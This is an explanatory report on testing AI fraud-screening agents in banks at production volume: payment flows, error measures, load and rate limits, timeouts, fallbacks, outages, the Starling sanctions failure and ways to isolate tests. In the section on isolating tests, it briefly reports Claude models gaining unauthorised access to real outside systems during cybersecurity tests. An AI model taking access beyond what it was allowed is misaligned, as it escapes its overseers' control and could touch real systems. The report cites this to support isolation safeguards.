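# Testing AI fraud-screening agents at production volume and keeping human review in financial workflows

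## What does a fraud-screening agent do, and where does it sit in a payment workflow?

A fraud-screening agent is software that uses a language model to gather evidence on a payment, or on an alert about a payment, and then returns a finding or takes an action. Banks and payment firms have screened payments by computer for decades, mostly with fixed rules and statistical models that give each payment a risk score. Human reviewers start from that score. They check the customer's history and the account on the other side, decide whether the payment looks wrong, and write down why. Agents are now taking over parts of that work.

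A firm that hands such work to an agent needs to know how the agent will behave at production volume, which for a large bank can mean millions of payments a day. It also has to decide which decisions to leave to people. Public evidence on either point is thin. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, surveyed the research and found little on fraud at banks, partly because firms can hardly publish such research without exposing details an adversary could use. Much of the closest evidence is about detecting money laundering, which is a related but different job.

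### One card payment and one bank transfer

Suppose a customer buys a £600 laptop online with a debit card. Payment Expert's *The four-party card model* (2026) identifies four parties to a card payment: the cardholder, the merchant, the issuer (the cardholder's bank) and the acquirer (the merchant's bank). A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks. When the customer clicks "pay", the acquirer sends an authorisation request through the network to the issuer, which approves or declines it within seconds, according to Visa (2026).

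Several systems may score the payment in those seconds. The merchant's payment company may go first; Stripe's *How we built it* says Stripe's check takes under 100 milliseconds. The card network can add its own score. Visa said in 2019 that its models weigh more than 500 attributes in about one millisecond and that it passes the result to the issuer. The issuer then checks that the card is valid and that the money or credit is available, which is the core of authorisation as defined in Lloyds Bank's *Essential payment terms to help UK businesses thrive*. It also runs its own rules and classifier. A rule is a fixed condition, such as "decline if the owner has reported this card stolen". A classifier is a statistical model, trained on past payments, that calculates a fraud score from the details of a new one. The issuer then approves the payment, declines it, or flags it for follow-up with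 the cardholder.

After approval, the banks exchange the details of what they owe each other (clearing) and then move the money (settlement). Spark's *Four-Party Model*, a vendor's glossary entry, gives rough timings of two to three seconds for authorisation, 24 to 48 hours for clearing and a day or two for settlement. So an investigator who opens the case an hour after the purchase can still do something useful, such as blocking the card before the next purchase or warning the merchant before the laptop ships.

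A bank transfer can leave much less time for checks. Say the same customer sends £4,000 to an account they have never paid before. According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, in an electronic payment the payer instructs their bank, which checks for funds, authorises the payment, sets up the transaction with the payee's bank and then sends the money. On an instant-payment system, these steps can finish in seconds, and a thief can empty the receiving account soon afterwards. If the bank wants a person to review the transfer, it has to hold it first, and the law limits how long it can do that.

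*FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice for card payments. If a payment's score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert and a fraud analyst investigates. Firms also send analysts a random sample of payments regardless of score, because a new kind of fraud may score low. The analyst gathers evidence and writes a report, and the findings go back into the detection system as new rules or training data.

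The firm resolves each case by releasing the payment, holding it while contacting the customer, blocking it (often along with the card or account), or reporting it to the authorities. A classifier can trigger a release or a block without human review, and must do so for the vast majority of payments because there are too many for people to check. Holds and reports usually involve a person.

### Fraud, sanctions and money laundering

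That £4,000 transfer is subject to three kinds of screening, and a good test result in one only partly applies to the others.

Payment-fraud screening checks payments for theft and deception. It must finish before the issuer replies or the bank releases the transfer, which can leave only milliseconds, or hours if the bank holds the payment. When screening misses a fraud, the customer, the bank or the merchant loses the stolen money, while a false alarm loses a sale or leaves someone at a till with a card that does not work.

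Sanctions screening compares the names on a payment with government lists of people and organisations that firms must not deal with. It must also happen before the money leaves, because paying a listed party is a breach, but the firm can hold a matching payment while an investigator compares dates of birth and addresses. Missed matches are rare and expensive. In the UK and the US, a firm can face a penalty even if it did not know whom it was paying. False alarms delay payments for customers who share a name with somebody on a list.

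Money-laundering monitoring mostly looks for patterns across weeks or months of activity, after the payments have gone through. It mainly produces reports to the authorities, so reporting law sets the deadline, which is usually days or weeks. If the monitoring misses a case, a criminal keeps a working bank account and the bank may be fined. The main harm from false alarms is the large amount of staff time they take. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) cites an estimate from the software vendor Nasdaq Verafin that false alarms take up about 27% of the hours of anti-financial-crime teams.

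An agent that needs three minutes per case would be too slow to approve a card payment at a till, acceptable for a held transfer, and very fast for a money-laundering alert.

### Three measures of a screening system

Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, which is roughly the rate Stripe gives for online card payments. Suppose also that a classifier flags 300 of the payments, and 80 of those turn out to be fraud.

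Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 80 out of 300, or about 27%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that the system flags, here 220 out of 99,900, or 0.22%.

The last two numbers describe the same 220 mistakes. A false-positive rate of 0.22% sounds superb, yet nearly three out of four alerts are wrong, simply because legitimate payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to one. Research papers often fold precision and recall into a single figure, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

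$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the example it comes to 0.40.

Recall is the hardest of these to measure in practice because it depends on fraud the system missed. Victims of card theft usually report it eventually, but missed money laundering rarely has a victim who would report it, so recall figures for money-laundering systems are less reliable.

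### How an agent differs from a classifier

A classifier applies one fixed calculation to the same set of input fields for every payment and returns a score. An agent works in a loop. In each round, a language model receives the task and everything retrieved so far, then either requests to run one or more software tools or gives a final answer. *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for money-laundering investigations on blockchains, uses an agent of this kind. Each query depends on what the earlier ones returned, and the number of steps isn't fixed in advance. The investigation ends when the model requests no more tools and submits a valid result.

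Shuster and colleagues built an agent that investigates card-fraud alerts. In their example, an alert concerns a purchase 500 miles from the cardholder's home. A planning model proposes checking where the cardholder has shopped in the past week. Another model writes the code to pull those payments from the database and map them, and a third reads the map and finds two clusters, one around the home and one around the suspicious purchase. The planner then starts another step to investigate the second cluster. When further investigation seems unlikely to change the assessment, the system writes a report, which a separate model uses to classify the payment as fraudulent or legitimate. On two synthetic datasets, an investigation averaged 5.5 to 7.3 steps and read 110,000 to 250,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

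Sharma's agent, tested on simulated mobile-money payments, works under tighter limits. It has four tools for gathering evidence and a fifth for giving a verdict, and it must finish within a capped number of rounds. The evidence tools return the details of the payment, the classifier's score with the inputs that most affected it, the links between the accounts involved, and the most similar past cases.

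Most of the agent's value seems to come from looking things up. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a study of money-laundering alerts, a language model that was given only the alert scored an F1 of 0.41 at picking the cases to escalate, worse than conventional classifiers. A system that also retrieved evidence and checked its conclusions against altered versions of the facts scored 0.62, compared with 0.56 for a strong conventional classifier.

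The agent also writes a rationale for its verdict. For a classifier, a separate technique can list which inputs raised or lowered the score, but an investigator still has to turn that list into an argument. An agent writes the argument, which is convenient for the reviewer but also risky, because a wrong verdict can come with a fluent rationale.

People usually say a fraud-screening agent takes seconds or minutes to reach a decision. That is a sensible guess, given half a dozen steps, each with several model calls and some code to run. But none of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation that Gabani examined reported a clean measurement of the time per decision.

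### Why agents mostly come after the first score

A fraud-screening agent fits the investigation stage better than a step that must finish within 100 milliseconds, because a loop of model calls takes longer than that. Gabani observes that investigation often allows more processing time and requires reasoning over mixed kinds of evidence.

Cost is another reason to have the agent investigate only a small share of payments. Shuster and colleagues had about 500,000 test payments in each dataset. Investigating every payment would mean reading about 100 billion tokens per dataset, at 205,000 tokens per case, their average for one dataset with the map-reading model switched on. They investigated only the 1,500 payments on which a conventional classifier was least certain, about 0.3% of the total, which would take about 300 million tokens at the same rate. Those investigations raised the whole system's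 F1 score by 8.7% to 8.8%. Recall rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% on the other. Cheaper models would weaken the cost argument, but most payments would still contain nothing to investigate.

A second check does not always help, though. Sharma also had the agent review cases that a classifier had given middling scores, and the agent did worse than the classifier alone, with 65.0% of verdicts correct compared with 71.7%. Both experiments used synthetic payments, so the results may not hold at a bank.

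Some agents do not follow the usual order. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, reports agents that detect fraud in contact centres in real time. Agents may be able to keep up because a phone call lasts minutes.

Putting the agent behind a classifier starts to make the workflow modular. A modular workflow is divided into steps with defined inputs and outputs, and the firm can test, replace or stop each step on its own. For the £4,000 transfer, one step might collect the history of both accounts, the next might compare the payee with known fraud cases, and another might draft a finding. If the comparison step starts to fail, the bank can switch it off and leave the other two running.

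A human checkpoint is a step that cannot be completed until a person makes a decision. For example, a transfer may stay on hold until an investigator releases or rejects it. If the agent releases the transfer itself and sends the investigator a note, there is no checkpoint, even if the investigator reads the note promptly. Passing a case from an automated step to a person is called escalation.

### How far UK firms have gone

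The fullest recent count of UK financial firms using AI agents comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

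Firms could report more than one degree of autonomy:

| What the agents may do | Share of full-survey respondents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. Most of the agents were for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of respondents expected to be using agents within the coming year for sensitive activities such as initiating payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes.

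These figures have limits, some of which the regulators pointed out. The survey was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted when the survey opened. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after the 2024 edition, and that the results describe only the participating firms, not the whole sector. The percentages also count firms, so a bank with one coding assistant counts as much as a bank with agents in every department. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) puts the ten largest users' share of all reported AI systems at 43%. None of the published percentages covers fraud screening alone. An agent that investigates alerts and recommends an outcome would presumably fall under decision support, along with many agents unrelated to payments.

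The answers on oversight are more relevant to testing. DIGIT found that 94% of full-survey respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. Firms also knew much less about the AI they bought than the AI they built. Deep technical understanding was something 77% relied on for AI they had built themselves, compared with 24% for AI from outside suppliers. For supplier AI, most relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract, according to Lewis Silkin.

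## What changes when the volume rises from a sample to millions of payments a day?

A hypothetical bank handles 10 million payments a day, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, so each day it raises 9,000 true alerts and 99,900 false ones, a precision of about 8.3%. The bank passes every alert to an agent, which closes 90% of the false alerts and mistakenly closes 3% of the true ones. People review the rest.

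| Per day | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Alerts | 9,000 | 99,900 | 108,900 |
| Closed by the agent | 270 | 89,910 | 90,180 |
| Left for people | 8,730 | 9,990 | 18,720 |

On these figures the agent is very useful. It removes 83% of the human workload, and nearly half the cases that reach people are now fraud. But it also clears 270 frauds a day that the classifier had flagged, which add to the 1,000 that the classifier missed. If each of the 270 were for a £600 laptop, they would total £162,000 a day.

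A small sample would give only a rough estimate of that 3%. A thousand alerts contain about 83 frauds, of which the agent would wrongly close two or three. If testers found two, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 8%, or 27 to 720 wrongly closed frauds a day at full volume. Rereading closed cases is also a slow way to find these errors, because only one in 334 is a fraud. Somebody who rereads 100 of them has a 74% chance of finding no fraud.

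All of this assumes that the software works as well at full volume as it did in the test, but it may not, because more cases then compete for the same models, databases and budget. The example bank raises 76 alerts in an average minute and more in a busy one. Researchers have measured agents under load mostly on coding, web research and customer service, so their figures may not apply to fraud cases, but the mechanisms should.

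### Slow cases

An average response time can look fine while some cases take far too long. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed eight agent applications. Even when the system had capacity to spare, the slowest 5% of requests took, in the worst case, at least 6.6 times as long as the median request. The main cause was agents that had stopped making progress but kept calling the model and its tools. Two applications mostly avoided the problem, one because it strictly limits searches and the other because a supervising agent ends stalled runs.

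Tools also add delays. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports that they account for 13% to 48% of total time, with some calls taking orders of magnitude longer than others. In *Continuum* (2025), a coding agent's tool calls averaged 0.9 seconds with a standard deviation of 3.6 seconds, so a few were very slow. Even rare slow calls can affect many investigations. If an investigation makes 20 calls and each has an independent 1% chance of being slow, 18% of investigations will hit at least one slow call.

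Higher volume also causes queueing. When Wang and colleagues overloaded the system, waiting for the model took up as much as 69% of the total time. Queueing can build up quite suddenly. When they raised the load on a coding agent from 3.4 to 4.5 requests a minute, the number of model calls in progress rose by 83% but output rose by only 11%.

At the example bank, the slowest 1% of alerts amounts to 1,089 a day. If one of them concerns a held transfer, the bank may have to release or reject the transfer before the finding arrives. The slow cases are probably also harder than average, since long histories and many linked accounts take more steps to investigate.

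This shows up in the time from alert to finding, which should be reported at the median, 95th and 99th percentiles, with waiting, model time and tool time recorded separately. One run isn't enough, because results can vary widely between identical runs. When Wang and colleagues sent the same requests to the same coding agent twice, the number of model calls per request differed by 12.9 on average, against a mean of 17. Average response time was 25% lower in the second run, even though the agent hadn't been improved.

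### Limits on a shared model

A bank that rents a language model usually faces a rate limit, a cap on how much it can use the model per minute. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a cap of 10 million input tokens a minute for most Claude models on the highest standard tier, and 4 million for Claude Fable 5.2.

If each case takes 110,000 to 250,000 tokens, as with Shuster and colleagues' agent, 76 alerts a minute would use about 8 to 19 million tokens a minute, before allowing for busy periods. Text that the model has recently processed and cached does not count towards Anthropic's limit, so an agent that reuses most of its input would fit comfortably within the limit but might exceed it if the cache stopped working.

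Fraud screening can exceed Anthropic's rate limits even when its average daily volume is within them, because Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second. A sharp rise in traffic can also lead to rejected requests, and surges are normal in this work. In sanctions screening at Amazon, for example, case volumes spike when the lists update. The limits also apply to the whole organisation, so another department's large job can use up the capacity that fraud screening needs.

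A bank that hits its rate limit will see a burst of refused requests (error code 429), followed by a growing queue. It should count refusals and compare token use with the limit in its busiest minute. It should also record what the agent does after a refusal, since retries add load when capacity is already short. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected faults into the tools of agents running on older models and recorded 1.2 to 1.8 extra tool calls after a fault. Rate limits did the most damage of the fault types tested, but the evidence for that ranking is weak because the gap between rate limits and a mixture of faults was only 2.5 percentage points on 80 runs, or about two runs.

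### Timeouts and repeated actions

A timeout occurs when software stops waiting for a reply. Under load, replies take longer and more of them time out, leaving cases with no finding. What happens to those cases depends on a default that somebody may have chosen without much thought. If the workflow treats "no finding" as "nothing suspicious", it closes an alert every time a reply times out.

The bank can detect this by reconciling its alerts at the end of each day. Each of the 108,900 alerts should be recorded as closed, escalated or still open, and the bank should count alerts closed because the agent reached a finding separately from those closed by default.

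Timeouts have a worse consequence when the agent can act. A request may time out after the receiving system has already carried it out, and a retry then carries it out again. This is harmless if the request was to block a card, but a duplicate refund loses money.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested how agents handle failed tool calls, using simulated business tools. In one task, agents had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, they had to record an invoice. The researchers injected timeouts, delayed updates, partial writes and conflicts at three levels of severity. Agents that simply retried after an error duplicated an action in 20% to 76% of runs, compared with 0% to 20% for agents that first checked whether the action had taken effect.

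The study was small, with 25 runs per setting, and at the highest severity 35% of calls timed out, a rate no bank would tolerate for long. The invoice result is still useful. At that severity, agents that simply retried completed the task in 96% of runs but made duplicate writes in 76%. A test that checked only whether the final invoice was correct would have scored them highly despite the duplicates.

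The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across every attempt at one action, so that the receiving system can detect and ignore repeats. The bank can check whether this works by comparing the number of decisions with the number of actions in the receiving system's log. The agent's own log isn't reliable for this, because after a timeout it can't show whether the action went through.

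### Old data and incomplete records

Banks often keep several copies of their data so that many systems can read it at once. The copies take time to update, and heavy traffic can lengthen the delay. Suppose a thief sends three transfers within a minute and the third raises an alert. An agent reading a copy that is five minutes old would find no unusual activity, because the copy doesn't yet include the transfers.

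A British case gives an idea of the damage, although it involved account opening, not payments. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on the digital bank Starling, one of the bank's financial-crime controls had not updated correctly. This let 294 customers whom Starling had removed for financial-crime reasons open new accounts. Starling had filed suspicious activity reports on 161 of them before they did so.

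To catch stale data, the system has to record the age of each item when the agent reads it. The bank can also repeat a sample of lookups an hour later, still requesting the data as of the original time, and count how often the answer has changed.

Incomplete records are harder to notice at millions of payments a day. A database query may return only the first 500 rows, a reply may be cut off, or a case may be too long for the model to read in full. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out that a service can return a success code along with partial data. The agent then writes a fluent rationale based on part of the history, and nothing in it shows that the rest is missing.

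A small sample may contain few of the cases long enough to be cut off by a token limit. In *Continuum*, web-search tasks used about 93,000 tokens on average with a standard deviation of about 69,000, so a limit that suits the typical task would cut off many others. Limiting the number of steps doesn't solve the problem either, because *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that some tasks build up very large inputs in relatively few steps. It is more useful to compare the number of records the source holds for a case with the number the agent received. If they differ, the case should go to a person or be retried.

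### Switches to a weaker model

A fallback is a simpler model, rule or manual process that takes over when a component fails or is too slow. Having one is sensible, and Stripe's shared model gateway can switch models automatically, according to Phillippi and Cui's *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance*. The danger is that nobody notices the switch, because the findings keep arriving in the same format and perhaps even faster.

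Suppose a weaker model handles a quarter of the example bank's daily alerts. It closes false alerts at the same rate as the main model but wrongly closes 10% of the true ones instead of 3%. The number of wrongly closed frauds rises from 270 to about 428 a day, while the number of cases left for people falls by less than 1%, from 18,720 to about 18,560. A manager would not notice the extra missed frauds by watching the size of the queue.

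The bank can only find this out if it stores the exact model version with every finding and reports error rates for each version separately. The bank also needs to have tested the fallback on its own, at the volume it would handle if the main model failed completely.

### Rising cost per case

The model rereads the case so far at every step, so its input grows as the investigation goes on. Caching keeps this affordable because the model only has to process the new part. Phillippi and Cui say caching cuts costs by 60% for Stripe's agents. Without a saving of that size, a bank would pay two and a half times as much for the same work.

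Load can cause that loss. When many cases run at once, the serving system discards one case's stored text to make room for another's, then has to process the discarded text again at that case's next step. For a coding agent that Wang and colleagues tested, the share of input served from the cache fell from 91% at low load to under 4% at high load. Prompt design also affects this share. One of their research agents put a timestamp at the start of each prompt, which made almost every prompt look new. Removing the timestamp raised the share from under 1% to about 30% at low load.

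The first sign of trouble may be the monthly bill or a spending cap. Anthropic's highest standard tier stops at $200,000 a month, or about six cents for each of the example bank's roughly 3.3 million monthly alerts. Once the bank reaches the cap, requests fail until the next month unless it obtains a higher limit. The error has the same general code as an ordinary rate limit, so software that only waits and retries could keep doing so for weeks. A bank this size would presumably negotiate its own terms, and Anthropic offers a tier without a monthly cap. Tracking the cost per finished case and the share of input served from the cache daily would give much earlier warning.

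### Letting payments through or stopping them

When screening fails altogether, the bank has to either let payments through unscreened or stop them. Engineers call these failing open and failing closed.

The example bank handles about 417,000 payments an hour, of which 417 are fraudulent. If the classifier is down for an hour and the bank lets everything through, all 417 frauds succeed, compared with the 42 or so that the classifier would have missed. If the bank stops everything, it prevents all 417 but also holds up about 416,000 legitimate payments. With an average fraud of £600, stopping everything is cheaper only if delaying each legitimate payment causes less than about 60p of harm.

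That favours letting payments through, at least for a short outage and for payments like these. But thieves may notice that the checks are off, and if the fraudulent share rose to 1%, the break-even would rise to about £6 per payment. Longer delays also do more harm, and a late house deposit can do far more harm than a late transfer to a friend.

The firm that chooses between letting payments through and stopping them may bear only a small part of the harm from either. The type of payment and the refund rules determine who pays for a fraud that gets through, while a stoppage mainly hurts customers and merchants.

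PayPal collects some payments by direct debit, which means it asks the customer's bank for the money. In August 2025, PayPal's fraud-checking system failed and banks blocked about €10 billion of payments, according to a report in the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung cited by the BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'*. The German Savings Banks Association confirmed that there had been unauthorised direct debits. The sum is uncertain, since Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* reports that a banking source gave Reuters a lower range. It also reports that PayPal described the cause as a temporary service interruption.

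If the newspaper's account is right, PayPal's system let suspicious requests through to the banks when it failed, and some banks then stopped PayPal's direct debits. Online merchants and customers had no say in how PayPal's system handled failures or in how the banks responded, but they faced delayed payments, according to TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions*.

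During an outage, a bank could use a few simple rules to let through small payments to familiar payees and hold large first-time transfers. It would normally hold any payment it could not screen for sanctions, but it could delay money-laundering monitoring.

If the agent is down but the classifier still works, about 4,500 alerts an hour go to human reviewers instead of 780. The bank can leave alerts waiting, which extends any holds on the payments, or close some of them unread. It needs to decide which before the outage, because otherwise the software will follow its default.

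### Starling Bank's missing alerts

A fault in a running system can be harder to notice than an outage. Starling Bank's automated sanctions screening had a fault for more than five years while appearing to run. The system compared customers' names with the UK government's list of people under financial sanctions. The bank grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to about 3.6 million in 2023.

According to the FCA, from 20 July 2017 a configuration error limited Starling's sanctions screening to listed people with UK citizenship or residency, 39 out of 3,088. Between 1 July 2022 and 30 January 2023, the system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers. Starling's compliance and risk staff discovered this in January 2023, when they began a full review of the screening.

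Starling corrected the configuration and rescreened its 3.5 million active customers in two weeks. This produced about 48,000 alerts, or roughly one for every 73 customers, after seven months with none. Most such alerts are false alarms, but at least one person on the sanctions list had opened an account.

Starling's growth made the error matter more, though volume didn't cause it, and some of the bank's other arrangements had not kept up. It still screened existing customers only once every 14 days, an interval left over from when it was much smaller, and it checked payments with a tool designed for checking customers. A later review of nearly 4 million past payments generated 795,712 alerts and found potential sanctions breaches.

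Starling had no formal method for testing the screening system, either when it was installed or afterwards, and no record that anyone had tested it. It also didn't produce regular reports on the number of alerts. Such reports would have taken little effort and made seven months of zero alerts hard to miss. Most monitoring is designed to detect too many alerts or errors, so a screening system also needs an alarm for too few.

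The FCA had described the narrow screening almost two years before Starling traced it to the configuration error. In March 2021 it wrote to Starling that, in practice, the bank screened customers only against listed individuals known to live in or have links to the UK. Starling had accepted some of the resulting risk, for reasons the FCA considered limited.

The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426, reduced from £40,959,426 because the bank agreed to settle. The fine also covered a separate failure: Starling had opened 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. By the time it was fined, Starling had moved to daily customer screening, set up a programme of regular configuration tests and designed reports to track the number of sanctions alerts.

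## How can a firm test at full volume without putting payments at risk?

A bank can look for most of these faults before they reach a customer. It can test the agent on invented payments, then on recorded real ones, then run it beside the live process without letting it decide anything, and finally give it a small share of real cases. Each stage is more realistic than the last, and mistakes become more expensive.

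### Keeping a test away from real payments

A fraud-screening agent may have tools that block cards, release transfers, message customers or file reports with the authorities. None of these should work in a test, whatever the agent tries. Telling the agent that it is in a test is not enough. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four cybersecurity tests. The prompts ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

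Network isolation and separate passwords must protect payments during the test. The bank runs the agent on a network with no route to the payment system, the email and text-message services or the authorities' reporting portal. It replaces every tool that takes action with a stand-in that records the request and returns a realistic reply. The test environment has its own passwords and keys, which the live systems reject, so a tool pointed at the wrong address fails instead of moving money. Test records contain dead phone numbers and email addresses. Before each run, an engineer tries to send a payment and an email from inside the environment and confirms that both fail.

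Some lookups need stand-ins too, because a credit search may leave a mark on the customer's file, and a query to another bank reveals that somebody suspects the customer.

Capacity is easier to forget. The test needs its own quota, or it could use up the live agent's share of the rate limit.

### Synthetic payments

The safest test uses synthetic transactions. A program generates customers, accounts and payments, adds known kinds of fraud, and sends the payments through the workflow at whatever rate the testers choose. The testers know which payments are fraudulent because the fraud was added deliberately.

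Testing with synthetic data is a good way to find software faults. Testers can check that no alerts go missing, and they can create cases that a real sample might not contain, such as a customer with 40,000 past payments or two account holders with the same name and date of birth.

It is a poor way to find out how much real fraud the agent will catch, since the data contains only the frauds that somebody thought to invent. Synthetic data can also make fraud far too easy to detect. Sharma found an example in PaySim, a public dataset of 6,362,620 simulated mobile-money transactions, of which 8,213 are fraudulent. With the sender's balance before and after each transaction among its inputs, a classifier reached an average precision of 0.998. Without those two fields it reached 0.7677. (Average precision measures how well a model ranks fraud above legitimate payments. A perfect ranking gets 1,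 and a random one gets roughly the fraud rate, here about 0.001.)

The reason was a quirk of the simulator. In 99.45% of fraudulent transactions, the sender's balance fell by the amount sent, to within one unit of currency. The same was true of only 21.3% of legitimate transactions. A classifier could therefore find nearly all the fraud by comparing the fall in balance with the amount sent. This would not work at a bank where legitimate payments also reduce the sender's balance by the amount sent.

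To remove the shortcut, Sharma had to delete both balance fields as well as the field that held the result of the subtraction, because the classifier could derive that result from the balances and the amount. An agent that can look up balances could presumably find the shortcut too, and would write a sensible-looking rationale about it.

Testers can check for shortcuts by training a simple classifier on one or two fields at a time. If two fields nearly separate fraud from everything else, the simulator most likely created that pattern.

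A bank should also split its data into training and test sets by date, and keep each known fraud ring on one side of the split. Sharma trained the classifier on a random 80% of transactions and tested it on the rest, so it learned from some transactions that happened after the ones in the test. In a separate experiment, Sharma added 40 invented fraud rings of five accounts each. A classifier with information about links between accounts caught all 39 ring transactions in the test set, while one without it caught 30. But as Sharma points out, the experiment doesn't show how well either classifier would find a new ring, because transactions from the same ring could fall on both sides of the split.

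### Replaying recorded traffic

Replay means running recorded transactions through the system at their original speed or faster. The bank picks a period, perhaps a week that includes a payday, and feeds in the payments with their original timing. This traffic includes the surges, odd formats and long histories that simulators tend to leave out.

The hard part of testing on past payments is recreating what the bank knew at the time of each alert. If the agent investigates a payment from March using today's customer file, it may find a note that the customer reported the payment as fraud in April, which would make the agent seem more accurate than it is. The bank needs a copy of its data that shows each record as it stood at the time of the alert. The agent's clock must also be set to that time, or an account that was a week old at the alert will look six months old.

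A new version of the agent may request evidence that a recording of an earlier investigation doesn't contain. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) handles this by replaying the stored reply whenever the agent makes the same tool call as before, and sending later calls to the real tools once its path diverges from the recording. A bank could use the same method but should send the new calls to its historical copy, never to live systems.

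Replay can show whether the workflow copes with real traffic and whether a new version of the agent does better than the old one on the same cases, but it can't show how people would have responded to the agent's decisions. If the agent decides to phone a customer, the recorded data won't include the customer's answer. If the agent would have blocked a thief's first transfer, the data will still include the second and third.

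### Late and missing labels

To score a replay, the bank needs labels that record whether each payment turned out to be fraud. Labels often arrive weeks after the payment, because a cardholder may not notice a strange payment until the statement comes, and the bank must then investigate the claim.

The delay makes the agent look more accurate than it is. An investigator may confirm an escalated fraud the same day, but the bank learns of a wrongly closed one only if the victim complains. In the example bank, the agent wrongly closes 270 of 9,000 true alerts a day, or 3%. If victims report half of those within two weeks, a manager who checks then will see 135 mistakes among 8,865 known frauds, an error rate of about 1.5%.

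A bank can measure error rates more accurately if it waits for most of the labels to arrive or replays traffic old enough to have them. Fraud patterns change, though, so older traffic is a worse guide to next month's fraud. The bank can use an old period to measure error rates and a recent one to check that the agent still works. When it compares two versions of the agent, the labels for both should be the same age.

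Waiting helps less with money laundering, where few victims come forward and the label is often just an earlier investigator's opinion.

Blocked payments cause a different problem, because nobody sees what would have happened if they had gone through. Suppose a bank's old process blocked 1,000 payments during the recorded week and the new agent would have released 200 of them. The bank can't tell from the recording how many of those 200 were fraudulent. If it treats every blocked payment as fraud, it will count the agent as wrong even for releasing legitimate payments that the old process blocked by mistake.

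One way to estimate how many blocked payments are legitimate is to release a few at random. If a classifier would block 2,000 payments of under £50, the bank could release one in 50 and wait to see which prove legitimate. Refunds on those 40 payments would cost the bank less than £2,000. If ten prove legitimate, about 500 of the 2,000 probably were, though a sample of 40 gives only a rough estimate.

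No bank could do this with sanctions matches, and it is hard to justify for a large transfer that could empty a customer's account. For large transfers, the bank can phone the customer instead. This works well when a card has been stolen, but less well in a scam where the thief has told the victim what to say.

### Replay at several times peak speed

Replaying traffic faster than it happened shows where the system breaks. The bank raises the rate in steps, for example to the normal peak, then to two and three times that, and holds each step long enough for queues to form. Afterwards it returns to the normal rate and measures how long the backlog takes to clear.

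The test program must send payments on schedule even when replies are late. Suppose the example bank's peak is 227 alerts a minute, three times its average, and the agent can finish only 150. The queue grows by 77 a minute, so after an hour 4,620 alerts are waiting and a new one has to wait about 31 minutes. If the test program instead waits for a reply before sending the next alert, it will slow to 150 a minute, no queue will form, and the test will record normal response times.

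Replaying recorded traffic faster also shortens the time between transactions. At triple speed, three transfers made over three minutes arrive within one minute. A rule that counts transfers per minute should use the recorded times, or it will raise alerts that the same traffic would not have triggered at its original speed.

These tests are expensive if they use the real model. At the 205,000 tokens per case that Shuster and colleagues measured on one dataset, a single day of the example bank's alerts would take about 22 billion tokens. At Anthropic's highest standard limit of 10 million tokens a minute, that would take 37 hours without caching, so the bank would need a higher limit to replay a day's alerts within a day. It is cheaper to replace the model with a program that returns stored replies after realistic delays. That tests the queues, databases and retry rules, but it doesn't test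 the agent's judgement or whether the model supplier can handle the load, so the bank still needs at least one full-speed run with the real model.

### Breaking components on purpose

Fault injection means making components fail on purpose. A small program between the agent and its tools delays, corrupts or replaces some of the tools' replies. The testers then check whether the agent retries sensibly, passes the case to a person, or carries on as if nothing had happened.

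*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses seven types of fault: a timeout, an unavailable tool, a malformed reply, a changed data format, a partial reply, stale information and contradictory evidence. It also swaps some correct replies for wrong but plausible ones, which raise no error. It applies the same schedule of faults to every system it compares, so that none looks better because of an easier run.

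The fault rate applies to each step, so longer investigations are more likely to include a fault. With a 10% chance of a fault per step, a six-step investigation has a 47% chance of at least one. Testers who want to know how the agent handles a single failure should inject just one.

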